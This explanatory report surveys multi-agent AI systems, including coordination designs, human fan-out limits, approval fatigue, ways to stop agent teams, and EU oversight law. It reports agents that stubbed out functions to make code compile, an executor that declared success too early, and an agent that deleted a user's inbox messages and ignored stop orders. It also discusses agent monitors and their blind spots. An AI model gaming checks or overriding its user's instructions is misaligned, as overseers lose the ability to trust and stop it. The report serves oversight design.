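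In one system with no coordinator, agents claimed tasks through a single shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two agents could claim the same task. But agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. The file became a central bottleneck, and twenty agents achieved only as much as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

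Removing the locks reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts of the browser. Cursor then introduced planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out. At the end of each round, a judge decided whether to continue. Lin first reported that this design solved most of the coordination problems, but his follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes further problems and two more designs.

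| Design | Who decided what to do | What happened |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Equals with a shared file | Each agent for itself | Agents waited for locks and avoided hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner, before each round | The slowest worker held up the round, and the plan could not adapt until the next one |
| One continuous executor with workers | The executor, at any time | The executor paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared success too early |
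| Planners, subplanners and workers | Each planner for its own part | Cursor kept this design |

In the last design, a root planner is responsible for the whole task and does no coding. It can hand part of the task to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker has its own copy of the program and talks to nobody until it finishes. It then sends its planner a note with the result and any concerns, surprises or departures from the assignment. A similar note might have kept the footnote in the bus example from being lost, because a worker asked for its concerns has a reason to mention the parking charges.

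Cursor's system plans centrally but no longer approves changes centrally. It originally had a single integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the changes. With hundreds of workers, the integrator's work piled up, as the queueing model predicts. Cursor removed the integrator and let workers resolve conflicts themselves.

It also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin reports that without the rule the number of errors is small and steady, and he suggests that an agent clean up a copy of the program before each release. This may be acceptable for a browser that nobody relies on yet, but it would be a bad arrangement for agents that send e-mails or delete files, because their errors take effect at once.

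The agents ran for about a week and made about ten million tool calls. Lin told the developer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. Lin first reported that the browser had over a million lines of code, while Cognition's Yan later put it at 200,000. Neither figure shows much about how well the browser works, and Cursor did not intend it for outside use.

Lin began by asking whether ten times the computation could produce ten times as much useful work. He reports that the number of tokens processed rose in proportion to the number of agents, but a proportional rise in working features is harder to achieve. The table above also records a series of engineering decisions, not a controlled comparison, because Cursor changed its prompts and instructions along the way. Still, Lin could see in the logs why the equal agents failed, and more prompting did not fix their problems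 with locks.

Some of the worst problems came from the human instructions. When Cursor told the agents to implement the official specifications for browsers, they spent time on features that hardly anyone uses. The first browser also had a structure that could not grow into a complete browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. Because hundreds of workers followed the same instructions, these mistakes wasted more work.

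### The coordinator's crowded context

Cursor's continuous executor had nine duties, including planning, research, checking on workers, reviewing code and deciding when the work was finished. Lin thinks it was overwhelmed. An agent with so many duties also builds up a long history, because its plans, the workers' results and its own edits are all added to it.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a smaller case in more detail. Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, used four Claude Code workers to reorganise part of a program. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them in parallel saved roughly half the time. But the session became hard to follow, and Garg asked the coordinator to criticise its own decisions.

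The coordinator had earlier suggested checking on the workers, and Garg agreed. The tool returned a worker's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, instead of a short status report, and did so again at a second check. The coordinator named these checks as the session's largest use of tokens. Garg says he had no token counts to confirm this, but the transcripts did enter the coordinator's context.

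The workers' transcripts also stayed in the coordinator's history. If a transcript has 40,000 tokens and the coordinator takes another 50 steps, it rereads two million tokens, usually at a discounted price, for a question that one sentence could have answered. Garg is more concerned about the effect on the coordinator's decisions, because irrelevant text makes it harder for a model to pick out what matters, even when the context window has plenty of room. He therefore thinks workers are useful mainly because they keep searches and failed attempts out of the coordinator's history, and only secondarily because they save time.

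We can't tell from his session how much harm the extra text did. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent still outperformed a team when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming the extra text. But their agents answered short questions, while a coordinator may work for hours with irrelevant text in its context.

Two of Garg's workers also had to learn the same part of the program before they could start. He concludes that tasks that need the same background knowledge should usually go to one worker, even if they involve different files. In the bus example, one worker would handle both the traffic count and the passenger survey.

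Garg added four short rules to the coordinator's standing instructions. The coordinator should normally start two to four workers at once, avoid fetching a transcript to answer a simple question, forbid workers from running commands that affect the whole program, and combine tasks that involve the same files. He chose these rules for his own work with Claude Sonnet 5 and does not claim that they suit other models.

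Cursor also tried to keep its agents' contexts fresh by making them rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and by having the software summarise their history when it approached the context limit. These measures were not enough to make the continuous executor work, so Cursor eventually divided the executor's duties among several agents.

### One writer and several advisers

By April 2026, Cognition had changed its position. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still advises against having many agents write in parallel, but reports good results when one agent writes and others search, advise or review.

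Cognition now has a second agent review Devin's work before a person sees it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, and Cognition classes about 58 per cent of them as severe. The review works best if the reviewer starts without Devin's history of the task, which seems to contradict Yan's earlier advice to share everything. Yan explains that this history is long by then, which makes a model more likely to miss things, and that a fresh reviewer is more likely to question a choice that the user or Devin took for granted.

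A reviewer without the history has no record of the user's request, so the writer has to decide which of the reviewer's objections to accept. This is a sensible division of work, since the reviewer looks for faults in the code and the writer checks whether the proposed repairs fit the request. But if the writer has misunderstood the request, it may reject the objection that would have revealed the mistake.

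Yan doubts that using the same model to write and review code makes the reviewer biased, but he gives no measurements. The tests by Kim, Garg and colleagues suggest that a reviewer will share some of the writer's mistakes. An average of two bugs found also doesn't show how many the reviewer missed, or how often it objected to correct code.

Cognition also let a small, fast model call a stronger one for advice. The first version worked poorly because the small model could not identify when it needed help or what to request. The weak coordinators in Kim and colleagues' tests avoided this problem because they always delegated the work. Cognition's arrangement worked better between two strong models, with each task going to the model that was better at that kind of work.

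Like Cursor, Cognition moved towards central planning for its largest tasks, and Devin can now act as a manager that splits the work among copies of itself. Several of the problems from 2025 returned with this design. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about unfamiliar code, and treated workers as if they had information they had never received. Workers did not pass on discoveries that affected other workers unless Cognition arranged for it. Yan nevertheless prefers a manager to networks of agents that negotiate with each other, and calls such networks mostly a distraction.

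### Sixty-four agents and one test suite

Yan also observes that the most impressive demonstrations by large teams had a simple way to check success. A project from the following month is an even clearer example. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

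Bun's original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Its tests were written in a third language, so the same tests could check both versions, and they made over a million individual checks on some systems. After three hours of discussion with Claude, Sumner had a written guide for translating common patterns. Other agents worked out how each part of the program should manage memory. He then tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448.

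Much of the coordination came from about 50 workflows, each repeating a fixed sequence of steps. One agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, 16 of these groups, or 64 agents, ran at once. When the translated program produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the workflow sorted them by file and distributed them. No coordinating agent had to hold all of this in its context, and much of the planning was already in the guide and the order of the steps.

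The first attempt at the full translation went wrong within about two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the program. One agent ran a command that sets aside all unfinished changes, a second ran the command that restores them, and a third ran one that discards them. A separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and used four copies with 16 agents on each. One of Garg's workers also used the commands that set aside and restore changes, but it did no damage.

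Later, agents told to make the program compile replaced faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. Central control worked here as its supporters hope, because one change to the workflow redirected all the agents. But Sumner had to notice the problem first, and he spent most of the eleven days watching the workflows and reading their output.

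After eleven days, the new version passed every test on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged it. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Roughly 92 per cent of the 79 billion tokens were text that the model reread at a discounted price. Sumner estimates that three experienced engineers would have needed a year, but nobody measured this. He says he would not have attempted the translation without the agents.

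Users or developers later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced and that the tests and reviewers had missed. The team has fixed all of them. In one, an agent had written a temporary value of 64 with a note that a later phase should supply the right one. After that agent moved on, no other agent was responsible for the change, and no later phase made it. Some large projects exceeded the resulting limit.

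This project has better outside evidence than most. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic was distributing the new version. His finding doesn't show that 64 agents were the best way to produce it. A single agent with the same tests might have finished more slowly for less money, and neither Sumner nor anyone else seems to have tried this.

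### How widely companies use agents

Anthropic runs far more agents internally than Bun's 64. In August 2026, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to figures that the company published in September and Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company does not say how many worked in teams. Many may have worked alone for one employee, as coding agents often do at OpenAI, which says its researchers tend to run several sessions at once.

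A software monitor checks every action these agents propose before they take it. In August it examined more than a billion decisions, or at least 370 a second, and blocked about one in 47,000. Central approval at this scale avoids a queue because software can make many checks at the same time. A second system examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

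These figures measure how much the systems check, but not how well. One block in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor misses most of it. To find out which, someone would have to plant harmful actions and count how many get through. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own staff, so others may eventually be able to check such figures.

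Surveys include companies that publish no reports of their own. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed over 500 technical leaders. It reports that 57 per cent of organisations used agents for work with several stages, including 16 per cent that used them for processes involving several teams of employees. Nearly 90 per cent used AI to help with programming.

The 57 per cent does not measure how many organisations use teams of agents, because one agent can carry out a process with several stages by itself. With 500 answers, random error would be about four percentage points either way. Bias in who answered is a bigger concern, because technical leaders who already use agents may be more willing to fill in a survey from a company that sells them. In the same survey, 80 per cent of organisations reported a measurable return on their investment, but the return could be large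 or small and could come from single agents.

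## Studies of people directing many agents

A coordinator is supposed to give the person directing the agents one place to see, check and stop their work. How much this helps depends on how much one person can take in. Researchers first measured that in people directing robots, and newer studies follow developers and others who supervise software agents.

### How many robots one person can direct

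Fan-out is the number of robots or agents that one person can direct effectively at once. In the simplest model, it depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring the robot back to that level.

Suppose a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While it works, the person has time for 20/5 = 4 other robots. Including the first, she can direct five:

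fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Here that share is 5 of every 25 minutes, or a fifth, so five robots take up all of the person's time. Olsen and Goodrich also explain why a long neglect time isn't always an improvement. An operator can ignore a slow robot for longer because it takes longer to reach an obstacle, but the robot also gets less done.

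A person with five such robots is busy all the time and, like the reviewer in the queue model, has no spare capacity to catch up. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite earlier studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, one person should direct only three robots, since a fourth would keep her busy 80 per cent of the time.

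Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time to the formula. A robot that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another robot, or because she hasn't noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 5 minutes before it gets attention, fan-out falls from five to 20/10 + 1 = 3.

In an experiment to measure these waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated military aircraft in two half-hour sessions. The aircraft flew by themselves, but the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, which happened 7 times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one. Each person had one of four levels of software support, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

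Operators' failure to notice problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. With all the waits included, the predicted fan-out for the harder session was 36 to 67 per cent lower than the simple formula gives, depending on the level of support. The reduction was smallest for operators who only had to veto the software's actions.

One kind of support, software that highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested changes, seems to have backfired. The operators who had it spent so long improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft in trouble. Only three people used each version, so this could reflect the individuals more than the design.

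### Smarter robots, smaller screens and distrust

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood gave people 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and measured the average number making progress. The robots had to find ten targets in a maze. Simple robots stopped at every obstacle, bouncing robots tried to get around it, and planning robots worked out a path through the area they could sense. All three types had the same controls. Eight people took part in each test and raced for prizes, because earlier participants who were paid a fixed amount often hadn't tried very hard.

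| Robot | Fan-out, many obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles | Fan-out, many obstacles and a small display |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The robots' ability made the largest difference, but display size also mattered. Fan-out fell by 16 to 23 per cent on the small display, where people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

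Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, deciding what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows, so the simple formula, which treats interaction time as constant, overestimates how many robots one person can direct when the team is large.

Their first attempt to measure neglect time also gave values that were too high. They had timed how long a robot could run unattended, but in practice people stepped in before it got stuck, or gave it only short tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. They conclude that the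 robot's ability sets the upper limit, and that actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate.

For example, if an agent can work alone for an hour and needs five minutes of attention, the fan-out is 13. If the official doesn't trust the agents and checks each one every 20 minutes, she can direct only five agents. She can start many more if she trusts them to work alone for three hours, but each may spend two of those hours on bad work.

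### What carries over to software agents

The model's assumptions about the human supervisor should still hold when the agents are software, though other assumptions fit less well. The supervisor still solves one difficult problem at a time and has to recall what each agent was doing.

The formula treats interaction time as independent of neglect time. That is reasonable for a robot that needs a new direction when it reaches a rock, but an agent that works for longer usually produces more to check. If 20 minutes of work takes 5 minutes to review and an hour takes 15, fan-out is 5 in both cases (20/5 + 1 and 60/15 + 1). More capable agents then raise fan-out only if their work also becomes quicker to check, for instance because good tests replace some of the reading.

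The simulated robots also stopped visibly when they failed, but the worker that omits the footnote about parking charges from its summary keeps going, and its report looks finished. The official can't tell when the neglect time has run out, so unnoticed problems may matter even more than they did for the aircraft.

However, waiting is often less harmful for an AI agent than for an aircraft. An aircraft that needs a new route may fly into danger while it waits, but an agent that waits for permission usually does nothing. This only delays its work, unless the deadline passes or other workers need its result.

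Finally, the model assumes that the robots are independent and all need the person directly. Workers in a centrally coordinated team depend on each other and mostly deal with the coordinator, so the person may have far more agents than she talks to. Oskar Groth, the only person at the software company Cindori, gives an extreme example. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026), he describes one coordinator for each product or area of work, and another above them that sends him a daily summary of what needs his decision. Before this, he copied text between the agents himself.

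In two weeks Groth's agents made 5,001 commits, or saved changes to the code, and in five days they merged 662 proposed sets of changes to one product. If he had read all 662 himself, working ten-hour days and doing nothing else, he would have had about four and a half minutes for each. A separate agent reviews the changes, but he still calls himself the bottleneck. His account shows that one person can keep many agents busy, but commits measure activity, and nobody has independently checked the quality of the work or how much of it he understood.

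### Review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tracked human review at a company whose developers adopted coding agents. It analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes for a program, and a colleague usually reviews the changes before they are added. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the developers to double their output within a year.

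| Measure | Before the request | At the end of the study |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Much else changed at the company in the same months, so He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use was associated with a smaller rise, to 1.46 times. They could not randomise who used the tools, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

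The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because there were more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of careful attention to give. The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent of a much larger total, which implies that their number grew about ninefold.

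A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have read it carefully, since good code may need no comment. The study also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. But these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that has become harder to maintain. AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to the final decision than others of the same size, with the same author and in the same month.

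The study covered one company with generous budgets for AI tools, and it doesn't record how many agents each developer ran at once. It still shows that review capacity was the limit, because without more reviewers, the company could double its output only by letting software do much of the checking.

### Approving less with experience

Individual users also change how they supervise agents. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using records from Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before it acts, but users can let it run without asking. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop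 Illusion*.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. An unofficial summary, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy Anthropic*, gives interruption rates of 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions and about 9 per cent for experienced users. Together, the figures suggest that people move from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong.

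The data don't show whether the change makes supervision better or worse. Experienced users may have learned when to intervene, or they may give the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often. They may also differ from new users as a group, because people who were unhappy with the agent probably stopped before their 750th session.

Resilient Cyber also reports that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. This figure doesn't show how many harmful actions got through, and neither does the share of actions that Anthropic's internal monitor blocks.

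### Whether more requests make people careless

Approval fatigue means that people who receive many requests begin to approve them without much thought. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes two hypotheses that are not yet established. The first is that developers look less closely at requests as the number in a session grows. The second is that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt when needed look less closely at each request.

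*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of questions per session. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any commands. Reading more carefully would not have helped much in these cases, because the request showed the command and not its effect on the files.

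If reviewers tire, a system that asks for review more often can be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this in a model of a tiring reviewer, not in tests with people. Suppose a team takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. One system sends the reviewer the 100 actions that look most dangerous, including 16 of the harmful ones, and she catches 90 per cent of those, or about 14. A second system sends her all 1,000. If that tires her so much that she catches only half of the harmful actions, she stops 10. The second system does better only if she still catches more than 72 per cent.

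Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second relied on automatic review by a model. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, each of which they could set to "allow", "ask" or "never": spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

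The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group with rules blocked fewer of the unwanted actions. Its blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review (3 to 26). The rules did not reliably save time once the time spent setting them was included.

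People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Users mostly erred when answering individual requests, although they received fewer requests than those who approved every action.

Fatigue can't easily explain that result. People who had already set rules may have felt protected and looked less carefully, but Ting Yan compared three complete designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't identify the cause. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone, and someone who answers hundreds a day might behave differently.

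### Four ways to spend attention

A director can approve every action, approve the plan, check a sample of the work, or wait for alerts. The table uses invented times to compare these four methods for an hour in which the bus team takes 200 actions.

| Method | What the official does | Time needed | What she can miss |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Approve each action | Reads 200 requests for 15 seconds each | 50 minutes | Hidden effects of a command, and harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps |
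| Approve the plan | Reads one plan before work begins | 5 minutes | Anything the plan leaves out, and workers who depart from it |
| Check a sample | Examines 10 random actions for a minute each | 10 minutes | Rare faults, and harm done before the check |
| Wait for alerts | Investigates 4 alerts for 3 minutes each | 12 minutes | Whatever the alarm doesn't detect |

Approving each action is the only one of these methods in which a person reviews every step, but it leaves her almost no time for anything else. She also sees each step without its context. She might approve an agent's requests to search for traffic counts, open an evaluation and write a summary without noticing that the summary omits the footnote.

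A plan is much quicker to read and comes before any work is lost. The official could notice that it leaves out the fact that her town has no railway. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, instead of only asking about single actions later. But a plan can't include a problem that nobody has found yet, so this check would miss the parking charges.

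Sampling works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If 20 of the 200 actions are faulty, a random sample of ten includes at least one of them about 66 per cent of the time. If only two are faulty, the chance is about 10 per cent. The official can learn from a sample that a worker often misreads its sources, but can't rely on it to find a single e-mail that should not have been sent.

Alerts let one person cover the most agents because they take none of that person's time until something goes wrong. The aircraft operators with a 30-second veto worked in a similar way, and they still overlooked problems the software didn't flag. If the alarm is a language model, it may also make the same mistakes as the agents it monitors, or be less capable than they are. An alert is useful only if it comes early enough to prevent the damage.

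The methods miss different problems, so a builder can combine them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some. The bus team could read web pages freely, but it would have to ask before sending an e-mail and would be unable to delete files. The official would then answer perhaps five requests an hour instead of 200 and have time to check a few of the sources. The study also recommends reviewing code and approving actions as separate checks, because an agent may write a good program but delete somebody's folder while doing so.

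Reading the full record afterwards takes far more time. METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts for their review of a July 2026 incident that involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Experts needed half an hour per run to label much shorter failures. At that rate, one person would take about 650 hours to read all the transcripts.

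### Stopping the whole team

Noticing a problem helps only if the director can then stop the team. Ting Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Both instructions were text for a language model to interpret, and no software enforced them.

A hierarchy makes stopping harder because the person usually talks only to the coordinator. Suppose the official's coordinator directs several lower coordinators, which direct 30 workers in total. Each coordinator reads new messages only after finishing a step, which can take up to a minute, so her order to stop could take two minutes to reach the workers. If each worker acts every ten seconds, the workers can take 360 more actions in that time. The order may also never arrive, for example if a coordinator has crashed or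 leaves it out of its next message.

It is safer for ordinary software to keep a list of every running agent, including those that other agents started, and to stop them all directly. The software also has to block new agents, because a coordinator that is still running might treat the stopped workers as failures and replace them.

Stopping the agents is not enough if their permissions remain valid. A worker may have received a password or an access key, passed it to another program, or scheduled a task for the next morning, so the permissions that the coordinator delegated must end when the work does. One way to do this is to make every action pass through a gate that checks whether the permission is still valid. Once the official withdraws the permission, a worker that never received the order to stop can go on writing text but can't send an e-mail. Permissions that expire after a few minutes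 unless somebody renews them also limit the damage if the connection to the gate fails.

Ting Yan built a gate of this kind between an agent and its tools. The gate can forward each request, block it or ask the user. Its current version connects to only one tool server, so an agent with another route to the same files could get around it. Builders have to close such routes before relying on any gate.

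Blocking everything is simple, but the official may want to stop only the deletions and let the searches continue. The gate then needs labels that show which tools can delete something. A model assigns these labels, and in a test on 100 unseen tools, its label for the main type of action matched the one people gave for 90 per cent of them. The test deliberately included ambiguous and dangerous tools, but a partial stop could still fail to block a tool with the wrong label.

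Stopping a worker abruptly can itself do harm if the worker has moved only half of a set of files. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of an earlier state, let the director return to that state. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends them for other actions as well as for code. Checkpoints can't undo a sent e-mail, so irreversible actions like that need approval beforehand.

### What European law asks for

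Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, and interpret, ignore or overrule its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

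These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products already covered by EU safety rules. A team that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that writes briefings on bus fares probably would not.

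Article 14 does not limit how many agents one person may supervise, and it does not generally require a person to approve every action. A provider whose system puts a hundred agents under one person would still have to show that this person can oversee them effectively, and a long record of approvals without comment would be poor evidence of that.

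## Trials of designs that depend less on a coordinator

A builder who finds the coordinator slow, costly or unreliable can give it less to do, let the agents choose their own work, or remove it. The team still needs a way to decide who does what, so these designs rely on training, a written rule, a shared board or a set of tests. The director may lose some control, because a trained habit is harder to change during a run than a coordinator's plan.

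### Choosing an arrangement for each request

*The Orchestrator Bottleneck* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes OrchestRAte, a system that chooses an arrangement of agents for each request, whereas many builders use the same one for every request. It first works out which subtasks need results from which others. It runs subtasks one after another if each result shapes the next subtask, and at the same time if they are independent. If the subtasks form separate groups with dependencies inside each group, it uses lower-level coordinators. The dependency analysis needs no language model and takes less than 1 per cent of each request's total time.

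| Workflow | Kind of work | Reduction in cost | Change in quality |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Processing documents | Mostly parallel | 33% | −0.6 points |
| Checking compliance with rules | Mostly sequential | 28% | −0.3 points |
| Sorting incident reports | Highly parallel | 42% | −0.1 points |

The baseline ran every subtask in sequence, which suits the incident reports poorly. Choosing the parallel arrangement for that workflow from the start might have saved much of the same money. A fixed parallel system was also the fastest on such work. The figures for lost quality come from the authors' workshop slides, while the abstract of *The Orchestrator Bottleneck* gives a maximum loss of 0.7 points.

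Paul and Nandy also found that hierarchical arrangements lost their advantage once the coordinator used more than about 15 per cent of the team's tokens. This figure comes from three workflows and may not hold for others. The coordinator's share is different from coordination overhead. Suppose a single agent would use 30,000 tokens and a team uses 100,000, including 10,000 for the coordinator. The overhead is 233 per cent but the coordinator's share is only 10 per cent, so a team can stay below the threshold and still use far more tokens than a single agent.

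The rule requires the dependencies to be specified before work begins. In the bus example, it would probably treat the traffic counts and the passenger survey as fully independent, although somebody has to read them together. The official could at least read the rule and override it.

### Removing messages that add nothing

Another way to save is to keep the agents but cut messages between them. In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) first removed links at random from teams of four GPT-3.5 agents answering exam questions. Removing 10 to 30 per cent of the links improved performance by up to 2.83 per cent, so some of the messages had been useless or harmful.

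AgentPrune is designed to find those messages. It gives a weight to every link between agents, both within a round and from one round to the next. The team then works through five or ten training questions using different samples of the links, and the tool raises the weights of links that appear in successful runs. Another term in the calculation favours simple patterns of links. After training, the tool removes the links with the lowest weights, and the rest stay fixed for all later questions.

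The table shows its effect on two existing systems, each with five agents built on GPT-4.

| System and test | Cost before | Cost after | Success before | Success after |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AutoGen, programming | $8.83 | $7.34 | 85.4% | 86.7% |
| AutoGen, school mathematics | $73.21 | $59.60 | 90.1% | 92.9% |
| GPTSwarm, exam questions | $47.60 | $23.05 | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| GPTSwarm, programming | $57.49 | $29.80 | 84.5% | 85.0% |
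| GPTSwarm, school mathematics | $234.76 | $57.17 | 89.7% | 90.6% |

Zhang, Yue and colleagues report that the tool reduces the text agents read by 28 to 73 per cent. However, their counts for AutoGen on school mathematics fall by only 12 per cent, from 4.33 to 3.79 million tokens. GPTSwarm saved far more than AutoGen, perhaps because it had more unnecessary communication to remove.

The training also has to save more than it costs. Suppose the team tries ten training questions four times each, and every later question then costs half as much. The 40 training runs cost as much as 40 ordinary questions, so the builder breaks even after 70 questions, counting the ten used in training. A company that answers similar questions all day can recover the cost, but the official may never ask about free buses again.

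Pruning can also limit the influence of a faulty agent. When the researchers corrupted agents' instructions, a fully connected team scored 78.4 per cent on exam questions without pruning and 83.9 per cent with it. But pruning could also cut off an agent whose messages are only occasionally essential. If a link matters in one question out of fifty, ten training questions will probably not include one where it does.

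### Training the coordinator

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, receives a reward for the result and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) use this method to train a coordinator they call a puppeteer. At each step, the puppeteer reads the current state of the task and picks the next agent. Each agent combines a language model with a way of reasoning, such as criticising or summarising, and sometimes a tool. The run ends when the puppeteer picks one particular agent.

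The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a score in between for open-ended work. The researchers then subtract 0.1 times the computation used. Ignoring some details of the formula, a right answer that takes two units of computation earns 0.8 and one that takes five earns 0.5. The formula also penalizes late steps more than early ones, which encourages the coordinator to stop once it has a good answer.

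The average score of a mixed pool of large models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B, rose from 0.689 to 0.773 on four kinds of task during training. The best single-agent method scored 0.690. Token use fell in almost all settings, so the improvement did not come from spending more computation on the tasks. The average score of a mixed pool of small models rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and its scores fell on two of the four kinds of task.

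The trained coordinator sent more and more of the work to a few agents. In one example, it began with two agents that exchanged messages and later let a single agent continue its own reasoning. Training may therefore teach a coordinator when not to use a team. The workers did not learn, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that the existing pool of agents limits how much such a coordinator can improve.

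The puppeteer mostly chooses who acts next. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a coordinator that also learns to create workers and run them in parallel, in what the team calls an agent swarm. Only the coordinator learns, while the workers run on fixed earlier versions of the model, because the final answer alone doesn't show how well each worker did.

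The coordinator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × workers started + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + quality of the result

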